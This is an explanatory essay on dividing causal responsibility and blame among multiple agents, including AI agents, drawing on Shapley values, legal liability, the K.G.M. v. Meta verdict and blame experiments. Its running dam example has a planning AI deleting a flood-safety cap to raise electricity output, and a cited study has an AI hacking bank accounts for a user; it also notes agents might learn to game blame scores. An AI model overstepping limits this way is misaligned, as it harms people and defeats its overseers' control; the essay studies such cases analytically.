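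Acting in proportion is never the best policy here because the responsible agent receives, on average, only 38% of a full restriction, compared with 50% if the overseer restricts A alone. It could do better if a mild restriction, such as requiring human approval for large releases, prevented most floods. The calculation also assumes that only the responsible agent would cause another flood. If all three agents run the same model with the same instructions, any of them might have caused the flood, and the overseer should correct all three.

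The overseer can also gather more evidence. When restricting an innocent agent carries a loss of 80, even the best policy in the table has an average loss of 90, so an investigation certain to identify the responsible agent would be worth up to 90.

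## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Once an investigator knows which actions caused a harm, someone may still have to decide how much of it to assign to each agent. In the dam variant with one gate of 400 and two of 200, all three gates helped flood the village, but only the large gate was necessary. An equal split would ignore this difference.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. Each winning voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election.

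The large gate is decisive as things stand, so its degree is 1. A small gate becomes decisive if the other small gate stays shut, because the total is then 600 and shutting this one too brings it below 500. Making a small gate decisive therefore takes one change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3 for the job's success, and the system can survive the failure of any two. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. After a catastrophe, a degree of 1 for an action means that correcting that action alone would have prevented the harm.

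An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the causal model used. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first, Billy's degree of responsibility for breaking it is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the modeller may suppose that Billy's accurate throw would have missed, and 1/2 if not.

### The Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility can't be used as shares of a bill, because they don't add up to 1. The degrees for the three gates total 2, so charging their owners on this basis would collect twice the loss. With ten gates of 60, each gate has a degree of 1/2, and the owners would pay five times the loss.

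The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, always divides the whole loss exactly. Imagine that the agents act one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's share is the average amount of harm that it adds when its turn comes:

share of agent i = Σ w(S) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

w(S) = s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of agents, S is any group without agent i, and s is its size. The value v(S) is the harm S would do if nobody else acted, and the weight w(S) is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before i.

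Three gates can open in six orders. If the large gate opens second or third, it brings the total above 500 and starts the flood. This happens in four of the six orders, so its share of the responsibility is 2/3. In the other two orders, the large gate opens first and the small gate that opens next starts the flood, so each small gate has a share of 1/6.

| Gates | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
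|---|---|---|
| Two of 300 | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two of 600 at once | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Ten of 60 | 1/2 each | 1/10 each |
| One of 400 and two of 200 | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |

As the first two rows show, the Shapley value gives the same shares whether both gates were needed or either was enough. An engineer needs to know which it was, but it may not matter to someone dividing a bill.

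The Shapley value also depends on how we count the agents. Suppose we include the planning agent that deleted the cap. If the water came from one gate of 600, the planning agent and the gate agent were both necessary, so each gets a share of 1/2. If it came from ten gates of 60, the planning agent's share falls to 2/11, or about 18%, although it did the same thing and the same amount of water reached the village. A company that supplied the planning agent would therefore prefer a dam with many gate agents. The planning agent's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1 in both cases. One remedy is to treat agents with the same owner or the same software as a single agent, but someone has to decide this before calculating the shares.

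The calculation also does not replace a test for causes. If two flows of 600 arrive an hour apart, the calculation assigns each gate half the responsibility unless the investigator has already excluded the late flow.

Dividing the full loss among the agents gives each of them a reason to be careful. Lando, in *But-for Causation with Multiple Injurers*, explains how the but-for test can fail to do this. Suppose that each of two gate operators could take proper care at a cost of 10, and that carelessness by either or both would cause a loss of 100. If both are careless, neither passes the but-for test and neither pays, so an operator who expects the other to be careless has no reason to spend the 10. With Shapley shares, two careless operators pay 50 each, and one who is careless alone pays 100, so care is always cheaper. Lando finds that the Shapley value and the NESS test both remove the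 problem when the parties act simultaneously or without knowing what the others did.

### Agents that make many decisions

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several ways of dividing responsibility within a team of agents that act repeatedly. They call each agent's score "blame", although it does not depend on what the agent knew. The total to be divided is the team's shortfall:

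Δ = J(best policies) − J(actual policies)

J is the reward that the team can expect on average, with later rewards discounted. For any group of agents, one can also calculate how much of the shortfall they could have recovered by switching to their best policies while everyone else carried on as before. The five methods use these amounts differently:

- **Marginal contribution** charges each agent with what it could have recovered alone.
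- **The Shapley value** averages what each agent adds to the recovery over all orders.
- **The Banzhaf index** is similar, but gives every group of other agents equal weight.
- **Max-efficient rationality** assigns as much blame as it can without charging any group more than that group could have recovered.
- **Average participation**, their own proposal, divides what each group could have recovered among the members who matter, then averages over all groups.

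The table shows which methods have the main desired properties. All five methods also give no blame to an agent that could never have made a difference.

| Method | Total never exceeds the shortfall | Total equals the shortfall | No group pays more than it could have recovered | Equal contributors get equal blame | Better performance never increases blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
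| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker version | No | Yes | Weaker version |

The last column matters most if the scores are used as penalties in training. Suppose two gates irrigate farmland, and the result is worth 10 when both release the normal amount. Gate A releases far too much. If gate B still releases the normal amount, the crops drown and the result is worth 0. If gate B shuts, a few fields survive and the result is worth 1. If gate B shut while gate A released the normal amount, the fields would be too dry and the result would be worth 2.

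Shutting gate B is clearly the better response to gate A's mistake, but it raises gate B's Shapley share of the blame from 0.5 to 4, because gate B's policy now suits a bad partner and would be wrong for a good one. Gate B's blame falls from 1 to 0 under marginal contribution, and from 2 to 1.5 under average participation. An agent trained to minimise its Shapley share could learn to stop compensating for other agents' errors.

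Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem while also assigning the entire shortfall, treating equal contributors equally, and assigning no blame to agents that never affect the outcome. They also observed the problem in a simulation in which one agent could override another's moves, but doing so incurred a penalty. The overriding agent performed best when it had an accurate picture of its partner, but its Shapley score was not lowest then.

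Another of their experiments resembles the overdetermined flood. Four agents all made the wrong choice, and the number who would have had to choose differently to fix the problem varied from one to four. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned the whole shortfall to each agent, for a total of 400%. When two were needed, it assigned no responsibility to anyone, because no agent could have fixed the problem alone. The Banzhaf index assigned a total of 150% in that case. The total under average participation fell as the number needed rose, and its formula gives 100%, 73%, 33% and 7%. The Shapley value assigned a total of 100% every time.

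An investigator often has to estimate agents' policies from their past behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that errors in these estimates should never increase an agent's blame. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

Using a single best estimate of the policies typically gave an agent too much blame, and more so as uncertainty grew. Choosing the plausible set of policies that makes the team look best keeps the total blame from being too high, but can still give one agent more than it should get. The proposed solution is to give each agent the lowest score it would receive under any plausible set of policies, considering each agent separately. This never blames an agent too much, but it leaves more of the shortfall unassigned as uncertainty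 grows. With even a little uncertainty, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame at all. Average participation stayed closest to the scores it would have given with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total.

Such caution is appropriate if a high score leads to punishment, but less so if it determines which agent is inspected after a flood, because inspecting an innocent agent may do little harm.

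These scores describe average performance, not a particular catastrophe. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) illustrates the difference with agents that each control the traffic lights at one junction. A forward-looking score divides the extra waiting time that drivers can expect among the agents, while a backward-looking one is used to explain why a particular driver waited too long. The later work of Triantafyllou and colleagues on information states is backward-looking, so it is more useful for attributing responsibility for a single flood.

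### How far one agent limits another

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how much one road user or robot restricts another's options. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

(V′ − V) / V′

V is the range of moves that would let the affected agent avoid a collision, given what the other agents did. V′ is what that range would have been if the agent under examination had made the move people normally expect, such as keeping its speed and direction.

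In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe moves, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10% more safe moves, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. The measure doesn't depend on a collision, so it can also assess near misses. Surprisingly, a driver who slows down at a crossing may block more of another driver's options than one who speeds up and gets out of the way.

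The measure fails when the harm is overdetermined. George and colleagues describe a stationary agent that has no safe move left because two others are accelerating towards it from opposite sides. If either attacker had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the stationary agent, so V and V′ are both 0 and each attacker scores 0. The but-for test fails in the same way for two gates of 600. A separate score correctly shows that the attackers together removed all the victim's options, but it doesn't divide responsibility between them. George and colleagues recommend measures of group responsibility for such cases. Chockler and Halpern's definition would give each attacker 1/2.

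### Contributions too small to notice

Some harms consist of contributions so small that none seems to matter on its own. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a thousand torturers each press a button. In one version, each button gives a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks, which together cause agony. In the other, each button gives one imperceptible shock to each of a thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much in the second version, but no torturer makes any of them feel noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" act as wrongly as those in the first version.

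Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One is that pain can get worse imperceptibly, so each torturer inflicts a large total of suffering spread over a thousand people. The other is that the torturers together inflict great suffering, whatever each does alone. He then imagined a single torturer who adds one tiny shock to severe pain that the victims already have from natural causes. Only the first explanation condemns this person. Parfit at first recommended the second explanation because more people would accept it. In a later printing he wrote that the single torturer also acts wrongly, since it is hard to see why adding to harm from nature should be better than adding to harm from other people.

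McMahan agrees about the single torturer but rejects the first explanation. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, with no two sharing a victim. Each causes as much pain in total as a harmless torturer, but a million people with a slight annoyance is not as bad as a thousand in agony. According to McMahan, the harmless torturers' acts are so wrong because each knowingly adds to a very great harm to particular people. It makes no difference whether the rest of that harm comes from collaborators or from insect bites. By the same reasoning, an operator who knowingly releases 60 on top of a flow of 540 acts just as wrongly whether the 540 comes from other gates or from a storm.

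*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) argues that such acts are wrong because of their expected results. Its main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of a purchase is one chicken's suffering. At the dam, suppose a gate agent thinks the number of other gates that will open is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. Opening its own gate changes whether there is a flood only if exactly eight others open, which has a probability of 1 in 10. If a flood does 100 units of harm, the expected harm of opening the gate is 10.

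This explains why the agent should have kept its gate shut, but not what an investigator should conclude afterwards. Once we know that all ten gates opened, we know that no single one made a difference. Kagan accepts that a purchase would have zero expected harm if the customer somehow knew in advance that it would change nothing. An agent that knew the other nine gates would open could use the same excuse.

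Kagan denies that the harmless torturers, as Parfit describes them, are possible. If the victim feels no pain with no switches on, and no single switch makes a perceptible difference, then the victim must still report no pain after one switch, after two, and so on up to a thousand. But by then the victim is in agony, so at least one switch must make a perceptible difference, and each torturer risks flipping that switch. The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. The victim's answer must change at some point, but that might be because "pain" is a vague word rather than because two neighbouring settings feel different.

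Kagan also rejects the idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of the result. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives, but any one of them could have done more good by leaving to save somebody else. This is a sound objection to using shares to decide what to do, and it applies to the Shapley value, which also gives each rescuer five lives. The objection doesn't apply to using shares to divide a bill afterwards.

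Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Voters often think they are making real progress towards a candidate's victory, even though they know that one vote will almost certainly not decide it, and Nefsky thinks they are right. On her account, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. If ten gate agents open their gates at once, before it is settled how many will open, each helps to cause the flood, but an agent that opens the tenth gate after nine are irreversibly open does not. The NESS test would count the tenth gate as a cause too, if its water reached the village with the rest.

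Nefsky disputed Kagan's solution in a 2011 reply, and Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, objects to Nefsky's own. The difficulty is that if the victims will feel exactly the same whatever one torturer does, it is not obvious why "helping" should give that torturer a reason to stop. Nefsky's distinction is still useful for attribution, because it lets an investigator name all ten gate agents without claiming that any one of them could have saved the village.

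### When the group is at fault but no member is

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that a group brought about but for which no individual member is morally responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if that person is capable of acting as a moral agent, contributed to the outcome under the NESS test, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

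The choice of causal test can make it seem that no one is responsible for a harm. If ten gate agents each release 60 units of water and a flood follows, none of them counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the flood would have happened without any one agent's release. Under the NESS test, all ten contributed. Even then, there may be no one to hold responsible if none of the agents could see the other gates or had any reason to expect a flood.

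Voting can also lead a group to a decision that none of its members would have made alone. Suppose three agents must approve a large release of water, and the rules allow it if a majority confirms each of three conditions: the reservoir is full, the river is low and the village has been warned. Each agent doubts a different condition and confirms the other two. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the gates open, although each agent's own judgement was against the release.

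An investigator should look at who set up the group before accepting that nobody is responsible. Somebody wrote the voting rule, and somebody gave ten agents the same schedule without checking the total. It is more plausible that nobody is responsible when nobody was in charge, for example if ten independently owned dams on different tributaries each released an amount of water on the same day that would have been harmless on its own. Even then, a regulator might have been able to foresee the problem.

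### Who bears the risk that someone cannot pay

Courts have two main ways of making several wrongdoers pay for a single harm. Under **joint and several liability**, as in the EU directive, the victim can recover full damages from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the rest. Under **several liability**, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, as in market-share liability.

The difference matters when one of the wrongdoers can't pay. Suppose the flood cost 100, the court divides it by the Shapley value, and the owner of the large gate is bankrupt. Under several liability, the owners of the small gates pay about 17 each and the villagers recover only 33. Under joint and several liability, the villagers recover 100, and the two solvent owners pay 50 each if they divide the shortfall equally.

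Joint and several liability is easy to defend when the alternative is leaving an innocent victim uncompensated, but it can be harsh on a wealthy defendant who played a minor part in the harm. It would be especially harsh if combined with a test that counts even a gate leaking one cubic metre a second as a cause. The Third Restatement avoids this result by excluding trivial contributions to a harm that other causes were sufficient to produce.

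Many American states have limited joint and several liability. California generally keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. A jury usually sets the shares and can consider how badly each party behaved as well as how much it contributed to the harm.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury divided responsibility in this way in March 2026. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., began using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child and that her addiction worsened her mental health problems. She sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube, as well as TikTok and Snap, which both settled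 before the trial.

Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jurors could not consider the content of the posts and videos she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what their users post. This complicated the causal question, because the jurors had to assess the effect of the design as if they could separate it from the content, even though a feed without content would not have kept her attention.

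The plaintiff's lawyers had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that social media was the only cause or even the main one. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said her use had declined as she grew older and that she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Under the "substantial factor" standard, the jury had no way to say how the companies' contributions compared with everything else in her life.

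After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently agreed, one more than the law required. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It also recommended $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

The percentages divide responsibility between the two remaining defendants. They add up to 100, so they leave nothing for her home life or for the two companies that settled, and they do not imply that Instagram caused 70% of her difficulties. A Shapley calculation could produce the same split. Suppose Instagram alone would have caused 60% of the harm, YouTube alone 20%, and the two together all of it. Instagram then adds 60 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 70. But nobody can observe how her childhood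 would have gone without one of the apps, and the jury's figures are better understood as a judgement about the two companies' conduct and influence than as a measurement.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June and rejected their argument that Section 230 shielded them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She also declined to set the verdict aside. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her finding that "the evidence at trial was sufficient" in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

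Both companies have appealed. Meta filed its notice on 7 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), and YouTube followed on 13 July. Huamani (2026) notes in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* that the companies will set out their arguments in later filings, and that the verdict could influence thousands of similar suits.

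## Judging blame by what each agent knew and could have done

The jury in K.G.M.'s case judged the companies' conduct as well as their influence on her, and a test for causes covers only the influence. Deleting the cap caused the flood whether the planning agent did it by mistake or to drown the village, but the agent would hardly deserve the same blame in both cases.

Blame also depends on knowledge, control and intention. To apply these conditions to the variant with ten gates of 60, suppose also that the supervisor had asked the planning agent for more electricity. Here, saying that an AI agent "knew" something can mean that the information was in its input.

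| | Knowledge | Control | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | A note beside the rule explained that the cap protected the village | Could have left the cap alone | More electricity |
| Supervisor | Had not read the log entry about the deletion, though reading the log was part of the job | Could have left the alarm on | An end to false alarms |
| One gate agent | Saw only its own schedule | Could have kept its gate shut, but the village would still have flooded | Following the schedule |

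The planning agent is most to blame, because it had the information and an easy alternative. The deletion was reckless rather than malicious, because the agent was not trying to cause the flood. The supervisor's ignorance is a poor excuse. The gate agent is a cause under the NESS test but has a good defence on every other count.

### A formula for blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine two things: how far the agent believed it could reduce the probability of the harm, and what doing so would have cost. For an action a and an alternative a′,

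blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is the probability of the harm after a minus its probability after a′, or zero if the alternative was no safer. The cost c can include effort, time and danger. N must be larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's high cost counts as an excuse for not choosing it. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

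Suppose that on day 5 the supervisor thinks muting the alarm creates a 10% chance that villagers will drown. Muting it costs nothing, and N is 10.

| Alternative | Chance of drownings | Cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm on | 1% | 2 | 0.09 × 8/10 = 0.072 |
| Mute it and watch the river in person | 0% | 8 | 0.10 × 2/10 = 0.02 |

The supervisor's degree is therefore 0.072. Someone who had read the log would have known the cap was gone, and might have put the chances at 40% with the alarm muted and 4% with it on. Those figures give a degree of 0.36 × 8/10, or 0.288. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow either set of beliefs, but they think an agent's own beliefs are sometimes the wrong ones to use. A drunk driver may sincerely expect to get home safely, and a doctor may not know about a side effect because he was too lazy to read the warning. The supervisor's case is similar,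 though somebody still has to decide how much reading the job required.

The formula applies to one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If it pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent that does nothing is blameworthy only for the sixth death, to a degree of 0.8 if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice. Likewise, the supervisor is not blameworthy for the ruined houses, which no alarm could have saved.

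Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would not have planted it if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't hurt Sibella, so he intended only Rufus's death. An investigator could apply this test to the planning agent by rerunning it with the information that nobody lives below the dam any more. If it still deletes the cap, it probably did not intend to drown people.

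### When each agent expects the others to act

The formula gives odd results for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0 because he thought his own catch would make almost no difference. We also can't say that the fishermen should have believed otherwise, because their predictions were correct.

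To address this, Friedenberg and Halpern ask how far the group could have reduced the probability of the harm by coordinating, and how difficult coordinating would have been. They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members with the Shapley value. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordinating would have been very difficult, so there is little blame to divide.

If each of the ten gate agents was certain that the other nine would open their gates, each has an individual blameworthiness of 0. But if any two of them could have agreed to keep their gates shut at a cost of 2, with N again 10, the group's blameworthiness is 0.8 and each agent's share is 0.08. That share is more sensible than 0, but the cost of coordination is largely a guess. Friedenberg and Halpern concede that it may be impossible to fully model how a group might have coordinated.

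Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, changes the test for the individual instead. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome (under a refined version of the NESS test), and the agent believed that at least one of these was true:

- Some other action would have made the outcome less likely.
- Some other action would have left the outcome equally likely, but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

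The two approaches give different results for a firing squad of ten in which every member is certain that the others will shoot. One member's refusal would not make the prisoner's death less likely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives every member a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. Under his second condition, every member is responsible because each could have avoided being a cause of the death. The same applies to a gate agent that knew the other nine gates would open.

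Beckers is defining responsibility, which he treats as a precondition for blame, so the two accounts don't measure quite the same thing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a blameworthiness of zero in a similar case, where Jones poisons Smith but someone else would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot him. They find this reasonable because in realistic cases nobody can be certain that this would have happened. Their reply is fair for people, but Beckers has the better answer for a gate agent that can read the other agents' schedules, because that agent could be very nearly certain. If it thought there was a 1% chance that its own gate would matter, its blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account could be no higher than 0.01.

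The order of Beckers's two conditions also matters. In another example, an assassin can flip a switch that raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Because of the way the detonators are wired, flipping it also lowers the probability that his choice will be a cause of the explosion from 60% to 40%. If agents only had to avoid being a cause, he should flip the switch. Beckers considers the probability of an explosion first, so the assassin is responsible if he flips it.

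### Ensuring a harm and failing to prevent it

Strategic responsibility depends on the choices an agent had. An agent is actively responsible if its choice ensured the harm whatever the others did, and the harm was avoidable at the start. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the harm, given what the others did. Once the cap is gone, an agent that releases 600 ensures a flood. If two agents each do so, both are actively responsible, but neither is passively responsible, because the other gate would have flooded the village anyway. With two gates of 300, both agents are passively responsible, but neither is actively responsible.

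An agent can be passively responsible without having done anything. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) therefore combines passive responsibility with a test for actual causes. In its example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, the second killer would have.

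| | Actual cause | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

An inspection agent that could have restored the cap but never looked is like the guard. Each of the ten gate agents is like the waiter, but any two of them together are like the killers, since they helped cause the flood and could have prevented it by keeping both their gates shut.

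However, the model clears the waiter for the wrong reason. Karimian and colleagues describe the waiter as an innocent bystander, but in their account the waiter avoids responsibility because the second killer was ready to serve the drink. Without that backup, the waiter would have been responsible in both senses, like the killers. The model also assumes that every agent can see everything that has happened so far, so it can't represent a waiter who didn't know about the poison. An investigator would have to add a condition about knowledge to judge blame.

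### Risks that come to nothing

All these accounts start from a harm that has happened. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can be responsible just for creating an unnecessary risk, as someone is in law for leaving a gun within a child's reach.

In their first example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical AI can choose treatment A, B or C, which reduce the chance to 55%, 30% or 10% respectively. In their second, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005%, and stopping at a parking lot removes it. The table shows when the AI is responsible under three standards.

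| Standard | Treatment A or B | Car keeps its speed | Car speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm happened and the agent knew a sure way to prevent it | Never | Only if it crashes | Only if it crashes |
| The agent did not choose the safest option | Always | Always | Always |
| The agent increased the risk | Never | Never | Always |

None of these standards suits both cases. Under the first, a medical AI is not to blame for picking a treatment with a 55% death rate over one with 10%, because no treatment was certain to work. Under the second, a car is to blame for driving at all. The third is sensible for the car, but under it the medical AI is again not to blame, since even treatment A is better than nothing. Another option is a fixed limit on acceptable risk, but Gladyshev and colleagues point out that the law seldom specifies one. Their logic can express any of these standards, and they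 leave the choice to the user.

Under the second and third standards, a car that speeds up and crashes is exactly as responsible as one that speeds up and arrives safely. This bears on what the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called moral luck. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. We blame him far more if he kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty, yet the only difference, whether someone was walking there, is outside his control.

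Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also gives both drivers the same score, because it uses only what each driver believed before acting. They cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, which found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what actually happened when they judge punishment. A similar distinction would be reasonable for AI agents. Suppose two planning agents each delete the cap at a different dam, and an automatic check restores it at one of them. Only one village needs compensation, but both agents made the same mistake, and an engineer has the same reason to correct each of them.

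### Judging the risk after the event

People who know that an event happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this with an imaginary flood in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided in advance whether a city should take further precautions, and three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Others saw parallel evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and most found the city negligent for not taking those precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the bias had no significant effect.

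An investigator could easily make this mistake about the supervisor. Raising the estimated chances of drowning from 10% and 1% to 40% and 4% quadruples the blame, whether the higher figures come from a log the supervisor should have read or from the investigator's knowledge of the flood.

Records from the time help to separate the two. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) rejects AI agents' own explanations as evidence because agents construct them afterwards, and would rely only on records the surrounding system made at the time. One could also show the records from day 5 to engineers who have not heard about the flood and ask them to estimate the risk.

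### How people blame a human and an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge a human who sets a harmless goal and an AI that pursues it by illegal means. In the first of five experiments, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI higher than the user on causation (80 against 42), blame (78 against 45) and ability to foresee the outcome (68 against 38).

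The later experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who did what. These are the average ratings for blame:

| Scenario | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

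Participants blamed the human more whenever both parties knowingly took part in the crime, whichever of them gave the order. When only one party chose the crime, participants blamed that party more. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. But a human who decided to hack received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human.

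Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. Splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. These comparisons are weaker than comparisons within one experiment because the groups were recruited separately and their average ages differed by several years.

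These results suggest that people would blame the planning agent more for the deletion at the dam, where the supervisor asked only for more electricity. But the participants knew exactly who had done what, which people often don't know after a real catastrophe.

### Blaming the nearest human

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people in total, in which a team of two made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being the human they were judging. The researchers traced the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy.

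A lack of control doesn't necessarily protect people from blame either. In seven experiments, *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024) found that participants held passengers in driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected the passengers in driverless cars to foresee what might go wrong, even though they did not think those passengers had more control.

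*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such bias. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The results are easier to reconcile if people blame the norm-breaker when the evidence identifies one, and otherwise blame the human. But this cannot fully explain the results, because Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same clear decision.

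In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* lists examples including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a newer version, in which a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be taken together and the nurse is blamed for not noticing.

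Some operators do deserve blame. The supervisor chose to mute the alarm, had time to reconsider and could have switched it back on. The supervisor would be less to blame if the planning agent had sent 300 changes a day for approval, each identified only by a code, and the deletion had been one of them. The supervisor would then have approved the deletion with no realistic chance to understand it. An investigator should ask what the operator could see, how long the operator had to act, and whether refusing was a practical option.

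### Whether an AI system can be to blame

One reason to blame an AI system is that there may be nobody else to blame. If its action surprised everyone who built and supervised it, and they all took reasonable care, *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls the result a culpability gap, following the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Beckers shows that at least part of the usual analysis applies to machines. He counts an action as under an AI system's control if it results from the correct operation of its program, and he represents the system's beliefs as probabilities. That is enough for responsibility on his definition, but he leaves blame for later work.

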